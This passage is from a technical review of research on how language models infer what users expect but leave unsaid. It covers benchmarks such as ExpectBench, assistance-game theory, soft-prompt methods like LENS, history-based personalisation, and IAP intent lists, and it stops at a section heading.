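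| Model | Reasons | Reactions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.83 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.02 | 2.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.94 | 2.40 |
| Mean | 2.93 | 2.54 |

On this scale, 2 means minimal overlap and 3 means that the guess captures part of the note but not its core. In the gym conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview inferred that the user was satisfied with the routine and scored 1. These were leading models at the time of the study, so the small models on ExpectBench are not the only ones that have difficulty reading users. But a reason or reaction is not the same as an expectation. This test also lacks a human score, and another person might not have guessed the users' thoughts either, because many different thoughts could lie behind one short message.

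Jin and colleagues report two benefits from having the notes. The first is better prediction of behaviour. The same three models tried to predict a user's next message, once from the conversation alone and once with the user's notes added. A model judge rated each prediction's similarity to the real message from 0 to 100. With the notes, the average rose from 21.6 to 30.6, a relative gain of 41.7%. The predictions were still poor, since the judge's guidelines describe 25 as minimal overlap and 50 as a partial match. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, rising from 21.3 to 35.5.

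The notes can help models predict what a user will say next. In one successful case, a participant received a long itinerary for Paris that ended with questions about dates and budget. Without the notes, the models mostly predicted that he would give those details or ask about planning the trip. He had written in his note that the reply was "almost overwhelming", and when the models were given the note, all three predicted that he would ask for a shorter list. He asked for the top three things to do.

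But the size of the gain depends on the test conditions. Jin and colleagues kept only examples whose notes a model had rated at least 4 out of 5 for how much information they added to the visible conversation, so the result doesn't apply to ordinary notes. Participants could also write notes at any time, even after the chat ended. Jin and colleagues don't mention excluding notes written after the message the models had to predict, and such notes might reveal part of that message.

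The second reported benefit is a gain of 25.6 percentage points in win rate. Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies that had drawn dissatisfied notes, using each note as a guide. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The rewrite was the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. For comparison, they trained other copies on rewrites guided by users' follow-up messages instead of notes.

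They tested the resulting models on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests. GPT-4o compares each model's answers with those of a reference model. The win rates below are adjusted for differences in style.

| Training | Pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 0 | 22.5% |
| Rewrites guided by messages, WildChat | 1,000 | 41.5% |
| Rewrites guided by messages, ThoughtTrace | 450 | 43.6% |
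| Rewrites guided by notes, ThoughtTrace | 1,000 | 48.1% |

Rewrites guided by ordinary messages from the same conversations accounted for 21.1 of the 25.6 points gained, and the notes added the other 4.5. The notes also supplied more than twice as many training pairs as the messages. Jin and colleagues left the numbers unequal on purpose, because the notes reveal dissatisfaction that messages leave out. But this makes it impossible to tell how much of the 4.5 points comes from better guidance and how much from extra data. The researchers also didn't test rewrites by GPT-5.4 with no information from the user, so part of the 21.1 points may come from imitating a stronger model. Arena-Hard measures general performance on hard requests, not whether the trained model would have pleased the participants.

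Jin and colleagues warn that the notes are imperfect evidence too. People who know they must explain themselves may adopt clearer goals or stronger opinions than they otherwise would. For example, a participant might not know he wants a shorter answer until he has to fill in the form. People can also report only the thoughts they are aware of.

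## The argument for modelling expectations explicitly

From these two sets of low scores, Li and colleagues draw a conclusion about how developers should build assistants. Their argument has five steps:

1. Models satisfy few of the expectations that users later reveal.
2. Models also predict few of those expectations from the first request.
3. The kinds of expectation that models predict badly are largely the kinds they satisfy badly.
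4. Models therefore disappoint users mainly because they fail to infer what users value, and not just because they write imperfect answers.
5. Developers should therefore give models a representation of the user's expectations to draw on when they answer.

The first two steps are measurements, and they have the weaknesses already described. The conclusion depends on the comparison between kinds of expectation, because low scores on two tests could have separate causes.

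### Does failed inference cause the bad answers?

Li and colleagues describe a strong correspondence between the two tests but give no correlation coefficient. With ten dimensions, a coefficient would be based on ten points for each model. A shared cause could also produce the match. For example, one Compliance expectation is that a text include the information a specified search-optimisation model requires for each fable. A language model would struggle to guess this expectation, and it might struggle to meet it even when told, because it would have to know the search-optimisation model and apply it to every fable. If Compliance contains many such expectations, language models will score low on it in both tests without one failure causing the other.

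A closer test would compare how a model's answer scores on the expectations it predicted and on those it missed for the same request. Li and colleagues report only the comparison between dimensions. Even if the answer scored clearly higher on the predicted expectations, the prediction might not be the reason, because common wishes such as clarity are easy both to guess and to satisfy.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, do report a correlation, of 0.764, between how well models identified a user's preference and how well their answers met it. They tested ten models on 756 simulated histories in which a user reveals preferences through feedback in earlier conversations. For example, one simulated researcher wants to emphasise classical methods when writing with one colleague and computational methods when writing with another. Each model had to state the preference that applied to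 a new request and, in a separate task, write an answer that met it. The correlation fits Li and colleagues' account, but a generally stronger model would probably do better at both tasks anyway. The simulated users had also given enough feedback for a reader to work out the preference, which ExpectBench's users had not done when they sent their first request.

The direct test is to give a model the user's recorded expectations along with the request and score the answer as before. Nobody appears to have published this test for ExpectBench, and Li and colleagues report no scores for the answers GPT-4o wrote this way. *CUPID* includes a similar condition for its simulated users, in which the model receives the true preference before answering.

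### Telling the model what the user wants

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, ran a similar test on the standing instructions that developers write for their applications. They collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. For example, travel advice should include weather warnings. They varied which requirements the instructions stated and checked the answers against all of them.

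Models met a requirement 22.6% less often on average when the instructions left it out. When the instructions stated only one requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time. These results support Li and colleagues' position, since the models could usually meet a requirement once it was stated. But when the instructions stated 19 requirements at once, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama-3.3-70B met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, but models also failed to meet requirements that did not obviously conflict with any other, such as using analogies and examples.

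Crowding should matter less on ExpectBench, where the average list has about three items. The bigger problem with applying these results is that the requirements came from existing prompts and a model's suggestions, not from users' complaints. A model that reliably adds a weather warning when told to might still fail to write a letter with the right amount of humour.

Two other studies measure what happens when users reveal a task gradually. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, turned 125 tasks, including coding, mathematics and database queries, into conversations in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. Their system StateForge keeps a written list of the requirements still in force and gives the model this list before it answers. In another condition, the researchers gave the model the correct final list.

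In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used conversations that reveal a task piece by piece. They added a *mediator*, a language model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request for a second model to answer. The mediator follows rules that another model drew from a few failed conversations, each paired with a full instruction that had worked.

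In the table, the Qwen scores come from Zhang and colleagues and the others from Liu and colleagues, all on a scale of 0 to 100. The two studies used different tasks, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Model | Whole task in one message | Task spread over a conversation | With a written account of the goal | With the correct goal supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 77.8 | 36.7 | 46.7 | 54.9 |
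| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | – |

The Qwen row comes closest to the missing ExpectBench test. The model lost 41.1 points when it had to recover the task from the conversation, and the correct list restored 18.2 of them, or 44%. The rest of the loss remained even though the model had an exact statement of the goal, but it also still had the old conversation, with all its abandoned requirements. Length alone explains little of the loss, since conversations with as many turns but no changes of mind scored 73.4.

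So in this setting, failure to identify the goal explains a large part of the problem, but not clearly most of it. However, the simulated users had stated every requirement at some point, and the model had to keep track of them. ExpectBench is harder because the user has not yet stated the expectations, so telling a model about them could help more than it did here.

### Assistance games

The theoretical case for inferring goals is older than chat assistants. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the *assistance game*, a framework in which a person and an artificial agent share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's summary, the agent has no reward function of its own and tries to maximise the person's. It treats the person's behaviour as evidence of what they want.

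If θ is a possible goal and U(a, θ) is the value of action *a* to someone with that goal, an agent uncertain about θ should choose the action with the highest expected value:

Σ_θ P(θ | evidence) × U(a, θ)

The cover-letter applicant who didn't want the IB mentioned can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose 90% of applicants for the job would want the letter to mention the IB. Mentioning it is worth 1 to them and −1 to the others, and leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. Mentioning it has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so the agent mentions it and gets this applicant's letter wrong. If the agent asked first, the expected value would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, minus the value lost by interrupting the applicant. Asking is worthwhile only if that loss is below 0.1.

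An agent can therefore reason correctly about its uncertainty and still disappoint a user with an unusual wish. But it can use its probabilities to judge when a question is worth asking, which it couldn't do if it stored only its best guess, "mention the IB".

### When the person misunderstands the agent

Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that the agent's estimate of the reward may be wrong. The person may also be wrong about the agent, as in their example of the two switches.

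Their formal account has two models of the task. D^H contains what the person believes about the task and the agent's abilities, and D^R describes the agent's real situation. E is the set of the person's expectations, and P^H(D^H, R) is the set of behaviours, or *policies*, that the person thinks the agent might adopt if given reward function R. In this notation, their two properties of a reward function are:

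- R is *human-sufficient* if every policy in P^H(D^H, R) satisfies every expectation in E, judged in D^H.
- A human-sufficient R is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is optimal for R in D^R breaks at least one expectation in E, judged in D^R.

They then use the switches to prove that for some combinations of D^H, D^R and E, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. Suppose the supervisor believes that the left switch leads to the safe state, when the right one does. She might assign 1 to pressing left and 0 to pressing right. This reward is human-sufficient, but it sends the agent to the unsafe state. Reversing the numbers would produce the outcome she wants, but she would reject that reward because she believes it leads to the unsafe state.

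The example works only if she has to reward pressing a switch. If she could reward reaching the safe state instead, she would accept that reward, and an agent that knew the wiring would press the correct switch. This supports Mechergui and Sreedharan's broader point that expectations about outcomes can carry over from a mistaken model to the real task when instructions about how to achieve those outcomes do not.

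Their algorithm works backwards from the reward to the expectations. It uses the person's model to find the states that every optimal policy visits, which the person may want the agent to reach, and the states that no optimal policy visits, which the person may want it to avoid. It then looks for a policy in the real task that respects all these possible wishes. If it finds none, it asks the person about the states that stand in the way.

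On small grid worlds of up to 12 by 12, the question-asking method used an average of 1.4 to 14.3 questions, depending on the problem. A simplified version of inverse reward design, an earlier method that treats the stated reward as evidence of the true one, violated an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations. That earlier method cannot ask questions, so the comparison mainly shows that asking helps.

Something similar happens in chat. The applicant asked for "a bit more personality and fun", presumably expecting a modest change, and then complained that the new letter was too excited. His instruction would have worked on the assistant he had in mind. A model that had inferred he wanted a warm letter that a school would still take seriously might have avoided the mistake.

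The rest of the theory transfers less easily. Mechergui and Sreedharan give their algorithm the person's mistaken model, but a chat assistant has no description of its user's beliefs. The algorithm also needs a finite set of states to check, and nobody can list all possible cover letters. Finally, the theory assumes the expectations are fixed from the start, but the applicant's probably weren't. The formal work gives good reason to treat a request as evidence of what someone wants, but it doesn't show that a language model needs a separate component to do this.

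### The case for leaving inference to the main model

A language model trained on many conversations may adjust to what users probably want as it writes, without separately spelling it out. Yang and colleagues found some evidence of this. In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as the weather warnings. The reasoning model o3-mini guessed more of the unstated requirements than Llama-3.3-70B did, which suggests that better models need fewer explicit instructions.

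Liu and colleagues argue that scale alone cannot solve the problem. They divide a model's performance into two factors:

P(R | C) = Σ_I P(R | I) × P(I | C)

Here C is the conversation, I is a possible intent and R is a response. The first factor represents the model's ability to act on the intent, and the second its ability to infer it. Proponents of explicit modelling conclude that developers should assign these two jobs to different components. But the formula describes a single model's output, and it can hold even if no part of the system infers the intent separately.

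Liu and colleagues also argue that because users leave out information, a model has to fall back on what the average user would want, and a larger model only learns that average better. This is right about the applicant and the IB. But a separate component that reads the same request would face the same limit, which is why they propose giving the mediator a record of the user's past conversations.

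Their experiments also don't test the case where information is missing. They acknowledge that the model usually has all the facts by the end of the conversation, and one of the mediator's rules is to gather the numbers and relationships the user has provided along the way. A better model could in principle do this itself.

So far, better models have not reliably done so. When the task was spread over a conversation, GPT-4o-mini kept 62% of the score it got with complete instructions, while the much more capable GPT-5.2 kept 52%. In Zhang and colleagues' hardest conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 18.4% of the tasks, compared with 59.2% when it received each task in one message. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 22.4% and 60.8%.

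Training a model specifically to track requirements may help where general ability has not. Zhang and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on examples in which a teacher model tracked the changing requirements in its own reasoning. The trained model's score on the conversations rose from 0.296 to 0.461 without an external tracker, but its score on single-message tasks fell slightly, from 0.745 to 0.718. When they compared StateForge with simpler systems that recap the conversation using the same number of model calls and the same token budget, the differences were too uncertain to show that StateForge's structured list was better than an ordinary recap. Kleine Buening and colleagues, who train on users' follow-up messages, also don't use a separate model of expectations.

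Developers can guide such training with written principles for how a model should behave, such as those in OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A single model could learn that behaviour. But defaults for what users leave unsaid suit wishes that most users share. The default for cover letters would probably be to echo the job posting, which this applicant didn't want.

A model's own guesses are unstable, which is the main practical objection to relying on them. Yang and colleagues found that performance on an unstated requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as performance on a stated one. Model updates were also almost twice as likely to cause a large drop in performance on unstated requirements. Between two versions of GPT-4o released in 2024, answers became 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. A user who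 relied on skimmable answers would have had no warning. Stating the expectation in words would probably help, but a system that infers the expectation first could make equally unstable inferences.

Overall, the evidence supports Li and colleagues' claim that models need to get better at working out what users want, but it doesn't yet show that a separate representation achieves this better than training the main model does.

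### What "explicit" can mean

Li and colleagues say their method, LENS, shows the value of "explicitly modeling user expectations", but they also credit its results to modelling expectations "implicitly as latent guidance". These descriptions are compatible if "explicit" has more than one meaning.

| Meaning of "explicit" | What it requires | Does LENS qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct | The system forms a representation of the expectations and uses it to answer | Yes, as a few vectors |
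| Readable | A person can inspect the representation and correct it | No |
| Supervised | Training uses recorded expectations as targets | Yes for the connector between its two models, no for the answers |
| Probabilistic | The system keeps several possible goals and their probabilities | No, not in a form it can report |

In this report, explicit expectation modelling means the first of these, which covers both vectors and text, but the differences matter to users. If a system wrote "mention the IB framework" before drafting the letter, the applicant could delete the line, which he couldn't do with a vector that had the same effect. StateForge and the mediator produce readable text, but each gives the main model a single account of the goal, without the probabilities that an assistance-game agent would use to decide when to ask.

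The five-step argument gives no reason to prefer vectors to words. Li and colleagues justify that preference separately, arguing that expectations are too diverse and context-dependent for prompts to capture fully. Yet ExpectBench relies on short English statements of what users expect.

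## Passing inferred expectations to the model as vectors

LENS gives a chat model four extra vectors along with the user's request, without changing the model itself. The vectors are meant to carry the expectations the user left out. Li and colleagues report that this raised average ExpectBench scores by 0.20 points for one model and 0.11 for another. It is not obvious why the vectors should help, because their training does not reward good answers.

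### The three parts of LENS

The *observer* is a small language model that processes the request q and produces a representation of what the user expects:

z(q) = O_φ(q)

The *projector* converts this representation into vectors that the main model can take as input:

h(q) = P_ψ(z(q))

The *main model*, M_θ, is a larger language model that receives h(q) and the request and writes the text. The letters φ, ψ and θ stand for the weights of the three parts, and training changes only ψ.

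One version of LENS uses Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the observer and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the main model. The other uses Ministral-3B-Instruct-2512 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 in those roles. LENS needs the projector because the two models represent text differently, even when they come from the same company. For example, the smaller Llama model uses vectors of 2,048 numbers, while the larger one uses vectors of 4,096. Li and colleagues chose each pair from one family to keep the representations similar, although the two Mistral models belong to different generations.

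They describe the projector only as lightweight. If it is a single linear layer, the Llama version has about 2,048 × 4,096 = 8.4 million weights to train, roughly a thousandth of the main model's size.

### One request through both stages

In the first stage, the projector learns from requests with recorded expectations. Suppose the cover-letter request is one of them. The observer receives instructions, the request with its résumé and job posting, and a line with placeholder tokens in place of a written summary. Li and colleagues don't explain how they obtain z(q), but they presumably take the observer's hidden states at the placeholders. The projector turns these states into four vectors, which occupy four positions in the main model's input as if they were words.

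The main model then has to identify the user's expectations from the request and the vectors. The training program doesn't let it write freely. It measures how probable the model finds the recorded list, E(q), and adjusts the projector to reduce the negative log-likelihood:

L(ψ) = −log p_θ(E(q) | h(q), q)

The loss is the sum of one term for each token in the list. One of the applicant's recorded expectations is that the tone include subtle humour. If the main model gave "humor" a probability of 0.02 at that point, the word would add −ln 0.02 = 3.91 to the loss. Vectors that raised the probability to 0.05 would reduce this to 3.00. (These probabilities are invented.) The program calculates how small changes to the vectors would affect the loss, traces this back to the projector's weights and changes only those weights. Training makes three passes over the 6,000 training requests, using the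 AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.01.

In the second stage, LENS answers new requests, written q′, with the trained projector:

h*(q′) = P_ψ*(z(q′))

r(q′) = M_θ(q′, h*(q′))

Here ψ* stands for the projector's weights after training and r(q′) for the answer. For the cover-letter request, the observer and projector would work as before. The main model's prompt would still introduce the vectors as tokens for user expectations but would no longer ask for a list, so the model would write the letter. Ideally, vectors that made "subtle humor" more likely in a list would also make the letter funnier.

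Training doesn't change the main model's weights, so if a developer removed the projector, the model would answer as it did before. Everything LENS has learned about users is in the projector. Li and colleagues describe the first stage as enabling the main model to "internalize" expectations, which is misleading if it suggests that the model learns something. The word can only mean that the expectations reach the main model in the form it uses for its own input.

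### The design comes from work on reasoning

*SoftCoT* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced nearly the same arrangement for reasoning problems. Language models often do better on such problems if they write out intermediate steps, a technique called *chain of thought*. Other researchers had tried replacing some of these steps with vectors, but they retrained the whole model to do it. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B this way, it did worse than the original model asked to reason step by step. They suspected *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new data damages existing abilities.

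To avoid this, they kept the large model frozen and had a small frozen assistant produce "soft thoughts". The assistant receives an instruction, the question and N placeholder tokens. A trained linear layer maps the assistant's last-layer hidden states at the placeholders into the large model's space. The assistant doesn't write words, partly because choosing a single word discards information about the alternatives. Their example pairs Llama-3.2-1B with Llama-3.1-8B, as LENS does. Li and colleagues cite SoftCoT only for the idea of combining a small model with a larger one, though the two designs have much more in common.

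The important difference between SoftCoT and LENS is the training loss. SoftCoT trains its linear layer on the reasoning steps and the final answer, so the loss directly penalises vectors that lead to wrong answers. LENS does not use the main model's answers in training.

The earlier results also come from a different kind of task. SoftCoT was tested on mathematical, commonsense and symbolic reasoning, according to the survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). A program can check the answers to these problems, but a cover letter can succeed in many ways. *SemCoT* (2025), a later version of the idea, reported higher accuracy than competing methods, including SoftCoT, on most of its datasets when each method used a single vector.

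### Why would vectors for a list improve an answer?

LENS computes the vectors from the request alone, with fixed weights once training is over. In the notation of information theory, if E is what the user expects,

I(E; h(q) | q) = 0

Once the request is known, the vectors therefore provide no further information about E. They can still help by bringing in patterns that the projector learned from other people's requests, such as a common wish for shorter letters. They can also draw the main model's attention to something it could have inferred but would not have acted on.

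This can improve answers only if the main model treats the vectors similarly in both stages. There is some reason to expect this, since both stages use the same model, vectors of the same form, and the same words to introduce them. The vectors may also work like a written hint such as "personable, concise", which would be useful for either task.

But the loss also rewards vectors that would be useless as hints, because it counts every token of the recorded list, including its format and stock phrases. Many recorded expectations begin with "The user expects", and all are in English, whatever the language of the request. The projector could lower the loss by making short English sentences with that opening more likely. For a Russian request, this would help the main model reproduce the list but might push its answer towards the wrong language. Li and colleagues don't report how much of what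 the projector learns is format rather than content.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LATTE*, give a reason not to train such vectors on answers alone. Their system writes product reviews in a user's style, but a frozen model can produce a plausible review from the product's description without using the vector. If trained only on the reviews, the vector can therefore collapse and carry little information about the user. To prevent this, they first train a component to predict a representation of the user's preferences, without using the text the model will write.

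The same reasoning supports LENS's first stage, since the list of expectations gives the vectors something definite to represent. But LATTE then trains a second component, partly on the user's actual reviews, to convert the representation into a vector for the frozen model. LENS has no equivalent step, so it relies on the main model to apply the vectors to a task they were never trained for.

### Instructions about messages the observer never sees

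The observer's prompt is largely copied from the one Li and colleagues used to extract expectations from complete conversations. Its instructions are to extract only expectations expressed in the follow-up messages and not to infer unexpressed preferences. But the observer receives only the first request, so if it followed these instructions literally, it would have nothing to report. The instructions also conflict with the purpose of LENS, which is to infer what the user has not yet expressed.

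The mistake may do less harm than it would if the observer wrote a list for the main model to rely on, because the projector can adapt to whatever hidden states the prompt produces. The prompt is also the same in both stages, so the projector doesn't encounter a new kind of input after training. Still, the wording affects the hidden states, and a prompt that asked the observer to predict expectations might have given the projector more useful input. Li and colleagues don't report trying one.

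### The alternatives Li and colleagues rejected

Li and colleagues give two reasons for leaving the main model unchanged. Fine-tuning a large model takes a lot of computing resources, and it can easily alter how the model already responds. The first reason is clearly right for full fine-tuning. AdamW stores two extra numbers for every weight it trains, which would be 16 billion for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model but only about 17 million for a linear projector. LENS still needs some of these resources, because each training step runs the large model and backpropagates the loss through it.

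The LENS paper objects that text prompts often can't capture expectations fully, but this also applies to LENS's own training, since the projector learns to reproduce a written list. LENS avoids text only when passing information from the observer to the main model. Any nuance missing from the list is also missing from the training target, though the observer may pick up some of it from the request.

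They compare LENS with two systems that do change the main model's behaviour through training. Both use LoRA, with the same number of passes and learning rate as LENS. *SFT-Exp* trains the model to produce the recorded expectations and then has it answer requests. *SFT-Resp*, the only one trained on example answers, uses answers by GPT-4o, which was given each request with its expectations and told to satisfy them all.

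LENS scored higher than both training on answers and training on expectations. Li and colleagues say that training on answers mostly improves regularities of format and style, and that training on expectations fails because expectations vary too much between users and contexts for a model to generalise from them. They argue that LENS avoids this problem by treating expectations as "soft constraints instead of hard supervision".

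The explanation that expectations are too varied for SFT-Exp to learn from is hard to accept, because LENS's projector learns from the same expectations and should have the same difficulty. A likelier explanation is that SFT-Exp changes the weights the model uses to write its answer. Training the model to list expectations could therefore disturb its ability to write letters or stories, while LENS leaves that ability intact. This would support the argument about protecting existing behaviour, but it would not show that expectations are easier to learn as vectors.

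### Adding the user's history

A system with access to a user's past conversations can, in principle, infer things that no single request contains. If the applicant had previously asked for two cover letters and complained both times that they were grandiose, a model could begin the third more modestly. Researchers have tried many ways of turning such a history into vectors. *Personality Latents* (2026) describes several earlier ones, including Persona-Plug, which gives more weight to the parts of the history that are relevant to the current request. Three systems from 2026 differ from LENS in their inputs and in what their training rewards.

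| System | Input | Trained parts | What the main model receives | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | One request | Projector | Four vectors | Predicting the recorded expectations |
| Latent Personal Memory | The user's whole conversation history, then a question | A memory for each user and a shared network | Several vectors | Predicting the next words of the history |
| LATTE | The user's dated reviews and other people's reviews of the same products | A forecaster, then a connector | One vector | Predicting the user's next preference state, then the text of a review |
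| LatentPersonal | One to eight of the user's past exchanges | An encoder and shared LoRA tables | A correction to its weights | Producing the right response in the user's other exchanges |

Das, Amballa and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personal Memory*, compress a user's history into tables of numbers whose rows they call slots. For a question x and a memory table M, the system computes

softmax(W_Q e(x) (W_K M)ᵀ / √d) W_V M

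Here e(x) is a vector for the question, and the W tables are trained weights that all users share. The softmax gives each slot a share of attention according to how well it matches the question, and the shares add up to 1. A further small network turns the resulting weighted mixture of slots into a soft prompt vector. A question about food and one about work can therefore draw on different parts of the same memory.

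LATTE compares the user with other people. A review of a kettle says a lot about kettles, so Li, Yang and colleagues subtract what similar users wrote about the same product:

p_t = (v_t − b_t) / ‖v_t − b_t‖

In this formula, v_t is a vector for the user's review at time t, b_t is a weighted average of the other reviewers' vectors, and the division scales the result to length 1. The difference represents what is distinctive about this user's response. LATTE then predicts the next state from the sequence p_1, p_2 and so on, because tastes change.

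Li, Yang and colleagues use a simple model to show when order matters. Suppose the user's state moves by a vector g between reviews and each observation contains noise with total variance V. After nine reviews, the average of the states lags five steps behind the tenth state, which gives an expected squared error of 25‖g‖² + V/9. Using only the latest state gives ‖g‖² + V. The latest state is the better guess if ‖g‖² is greater than V/27; otherwise, the average is better. A forecast that follows the trend can avoid the lag while still smoothing out some of the noise.

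Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, insert the user's vector into LoRA itself. Ordinary LoRA adds BA to a table of weights, and their system, LatentPersonal, adds

ΔW_u = B diag(z_u) A

Each number in z_u strengthens, weakens or reverses one component of the shared correction. A and B are the same for all users and stay fixed after training, so a new user requires only a new z_u. During training, the encoder infers z_u from some of a user's exchanges, and the loss measures how well the adapted model produces the responses in that user's other exchanges. A second loss term discourages the encoder from storing details in z_u that don't help the model produce those responses.

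### What the history methods achieved

Das and colleagues tested their system on PersonaMem, which has multiple-choice questions about 20 users with histories of about 32,000 tokens each. With Qwen3-8B as the main model, the system answered 48.2% correctly, compared with 44.3% for LoRA and 53.3% for a model that had the entire history in its prompt. On questions about why a user's preferences had changed, it scored 80.8%, close to the 81.8% with the full history. But on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, it scored 33.3%, compared with 71.1% with the full history. Das and colleagues suggest that vectors are better suited to general preferences than to exact facts. If so, they might preserve a dislike of grandiose letters but lose the fact that the applicant spent nine years in China.

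Li, Yang and colleagues compared LATTE's reviews of Amazon products with the ones users wrote. They used ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. LATTE averaged 0.259, compared with 0.245 for the best competing method that compressed histories into vectors and 0.219 for a single fixed profile of the user. These scores measure how well the system imitates a user's writing, not how well it meets the user's expectations of an assistant, since someone who writes curt reviews may still want detailed travel plans.

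Chen and colleagues used four benchmarks and measured both word overlap and a score they call Content Personalization. The table gives this score for two of the benchmarks, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model. PRISM draws on real participants' conversations and feedback.

| Method | HiCUPID, 1 example | HiCUPID, 8 examples | PRISM, 1 example | PRISM, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past exchanges in the prompt | 3.85 | 5.52 | 4.11 | 5.84 |
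| LoRA trained on the user's exchanges | 5.57 | 6.26 | 4.05 | 5.23 |
| LatentPersonal | 5.95 | 6.24 | 4.28 | 5.79 |

Without any personalisation, the base model scored 3.57 on HiCUPID and 4.18 on PRISM. With one example from the user, LatentPersonal scored much higher than the base model on HiCUPID but barely higher on PRISM. With eight examples, putting them in the prompt scored slightly higher on PRISM than LatentPersonal did.

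Chen and colleagues also tested whether the vectors contained anything specific to the user. On HiCUPID, they replaced a user's vector with another user's or with the average of all users' vectors, and both did worse than the user's own. Without such a test, we couldn't tell whether a gain came from vectors that make every answer a little better regardless of who is asking. Li and colleagues don't report the corresponding test for LENS, which would give the main model the vectors from a different request.

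### Nobody can read the inferred expectation

The drawback of all these methods is that they represent the inference as numbers, which users can't read or correct. Developers also have trouble tracing the cause of a bad letter, because they can't tell from the letter alone whether the observer inferred the wrong expectations, the projector lost part of the observer's output, or the main model didn't use the vectors.

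An auditor would worry that the vectors contain more than the user's expectations. A résumé gives clues to a person's age and nationality, and a system could change its tone based on either without leaving a record. Storing the vectors across conversations makes this more serious. If a user wanted the system to forget an illness or a political opinion, nobody could simply find that entry and delete it.

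LENS offers a partial way to inspect the vectors, although Li and colleagues don't present it as one. A developer could give the main model the vectors for a request together with the first-stage prompt and have it list the user's expectations. But the model would also have the request, so it might infer some of the list from that instead of the vectors. The vectors might also affect the answer in ways the list doesn't reflect. Das and colleagues describe the slots in their system's memory as interpretable. The attention shares indicate which slots the system uses for a question, but a user who wants to correct the system also needs to know what those slots mean.

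Vectors are also tied to the model that receives them. If a company replaced its main model, it would have to retrain the LENS projector, while a sentence such as "keep the tone modest" would work with either model. *Personality Latents* reduces this problem by using one vector per person and a separate adapter for each language model, but people still can't read the vector.

Text may be less limited than the argument for LENS assumes. Chen and colleagues found that a frozen model gave substantially more personalised answers when its prompt included a description of the user's preferences, written by a person from past interactions. An automatic system would have to replace that person's judgement, but the description required no vectors, and the user could have read it.

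## Writing out the inferred intent, or asking, before answering

Amirizaniani and colleagues' method, IAP (Intent Aware Personalization), trains a model to list what the user may want and then answer with that list in context. People can read the list, unlike LENS's vectors. IAP's answers score better than those of the methods it was compared with, but the written intents may contribute little to the improvement.

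### How IAP works

An IAP response has four parts, each between its own tags. The model reasons about the question, writes a numbered list of possible intents, reasons about how to answer someone with those intents, and writes the answer. The same model produces all of this in one pass, so the list influences the answer only because it comes earlier in the text.

Amirizaniani and colleagues train the model by reinforcement learning, with five such responses to each question. The reward for each response is

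r = λ₁ r_pers − λ₂ r_contrast − λ₃ r_length

The λs are fixed weights. The first term, r_pers, is a rubric score. Each question comes with a list of aspects that this particular user wants the answer to cover, and a judge model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scores the answer 0, 1 or 2 on each. The rubric score μ is the average of these scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The second term compares the answer ŷ with a plain answer ȳ, which a frozen copy of the original model writes without listing any intents:

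r_contrast = λ × BERTScore(ŷ, ȳ) + max(0, μ(ȳ) − μ(ŷ))

BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning, so an answer loses reward for resembling the plain answer, and loses more if its rubric score is lower. The third term, r_length, is the number of tokens by which the intent list exceeds a limit, which Amirizaniani and colleagues set at 400.

The table shows a worked example with two responses to one question. All the numbers except the 400-token limit are invented, including the weights (λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0.5, λ₃ = 0.001 and λ = 0.1). The plain answer has a rubric score of 0.50.

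| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on four aspects | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Rubric score | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Similarity to the plain answer | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Shortfall against the plain answer | 0 | 0.125 |
| r_contrast | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Tokens over the limit | 0 | 50 |
| Reward | 0.75 − 0.04 − 0 = 0.71 | 0.375 − 0.11 − 0.05 = 0.215 |

If the five responses averaged 0.50, training would make A more likely and B less likely, intent lists included.

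The similarity penalty lowers the reward for an ordinary answer even when the user wants one. For example, some people who ask whether to change jobs want an ordinary list of pros and cons. How much this matters depends on λ.

### The written intent adds little by itself

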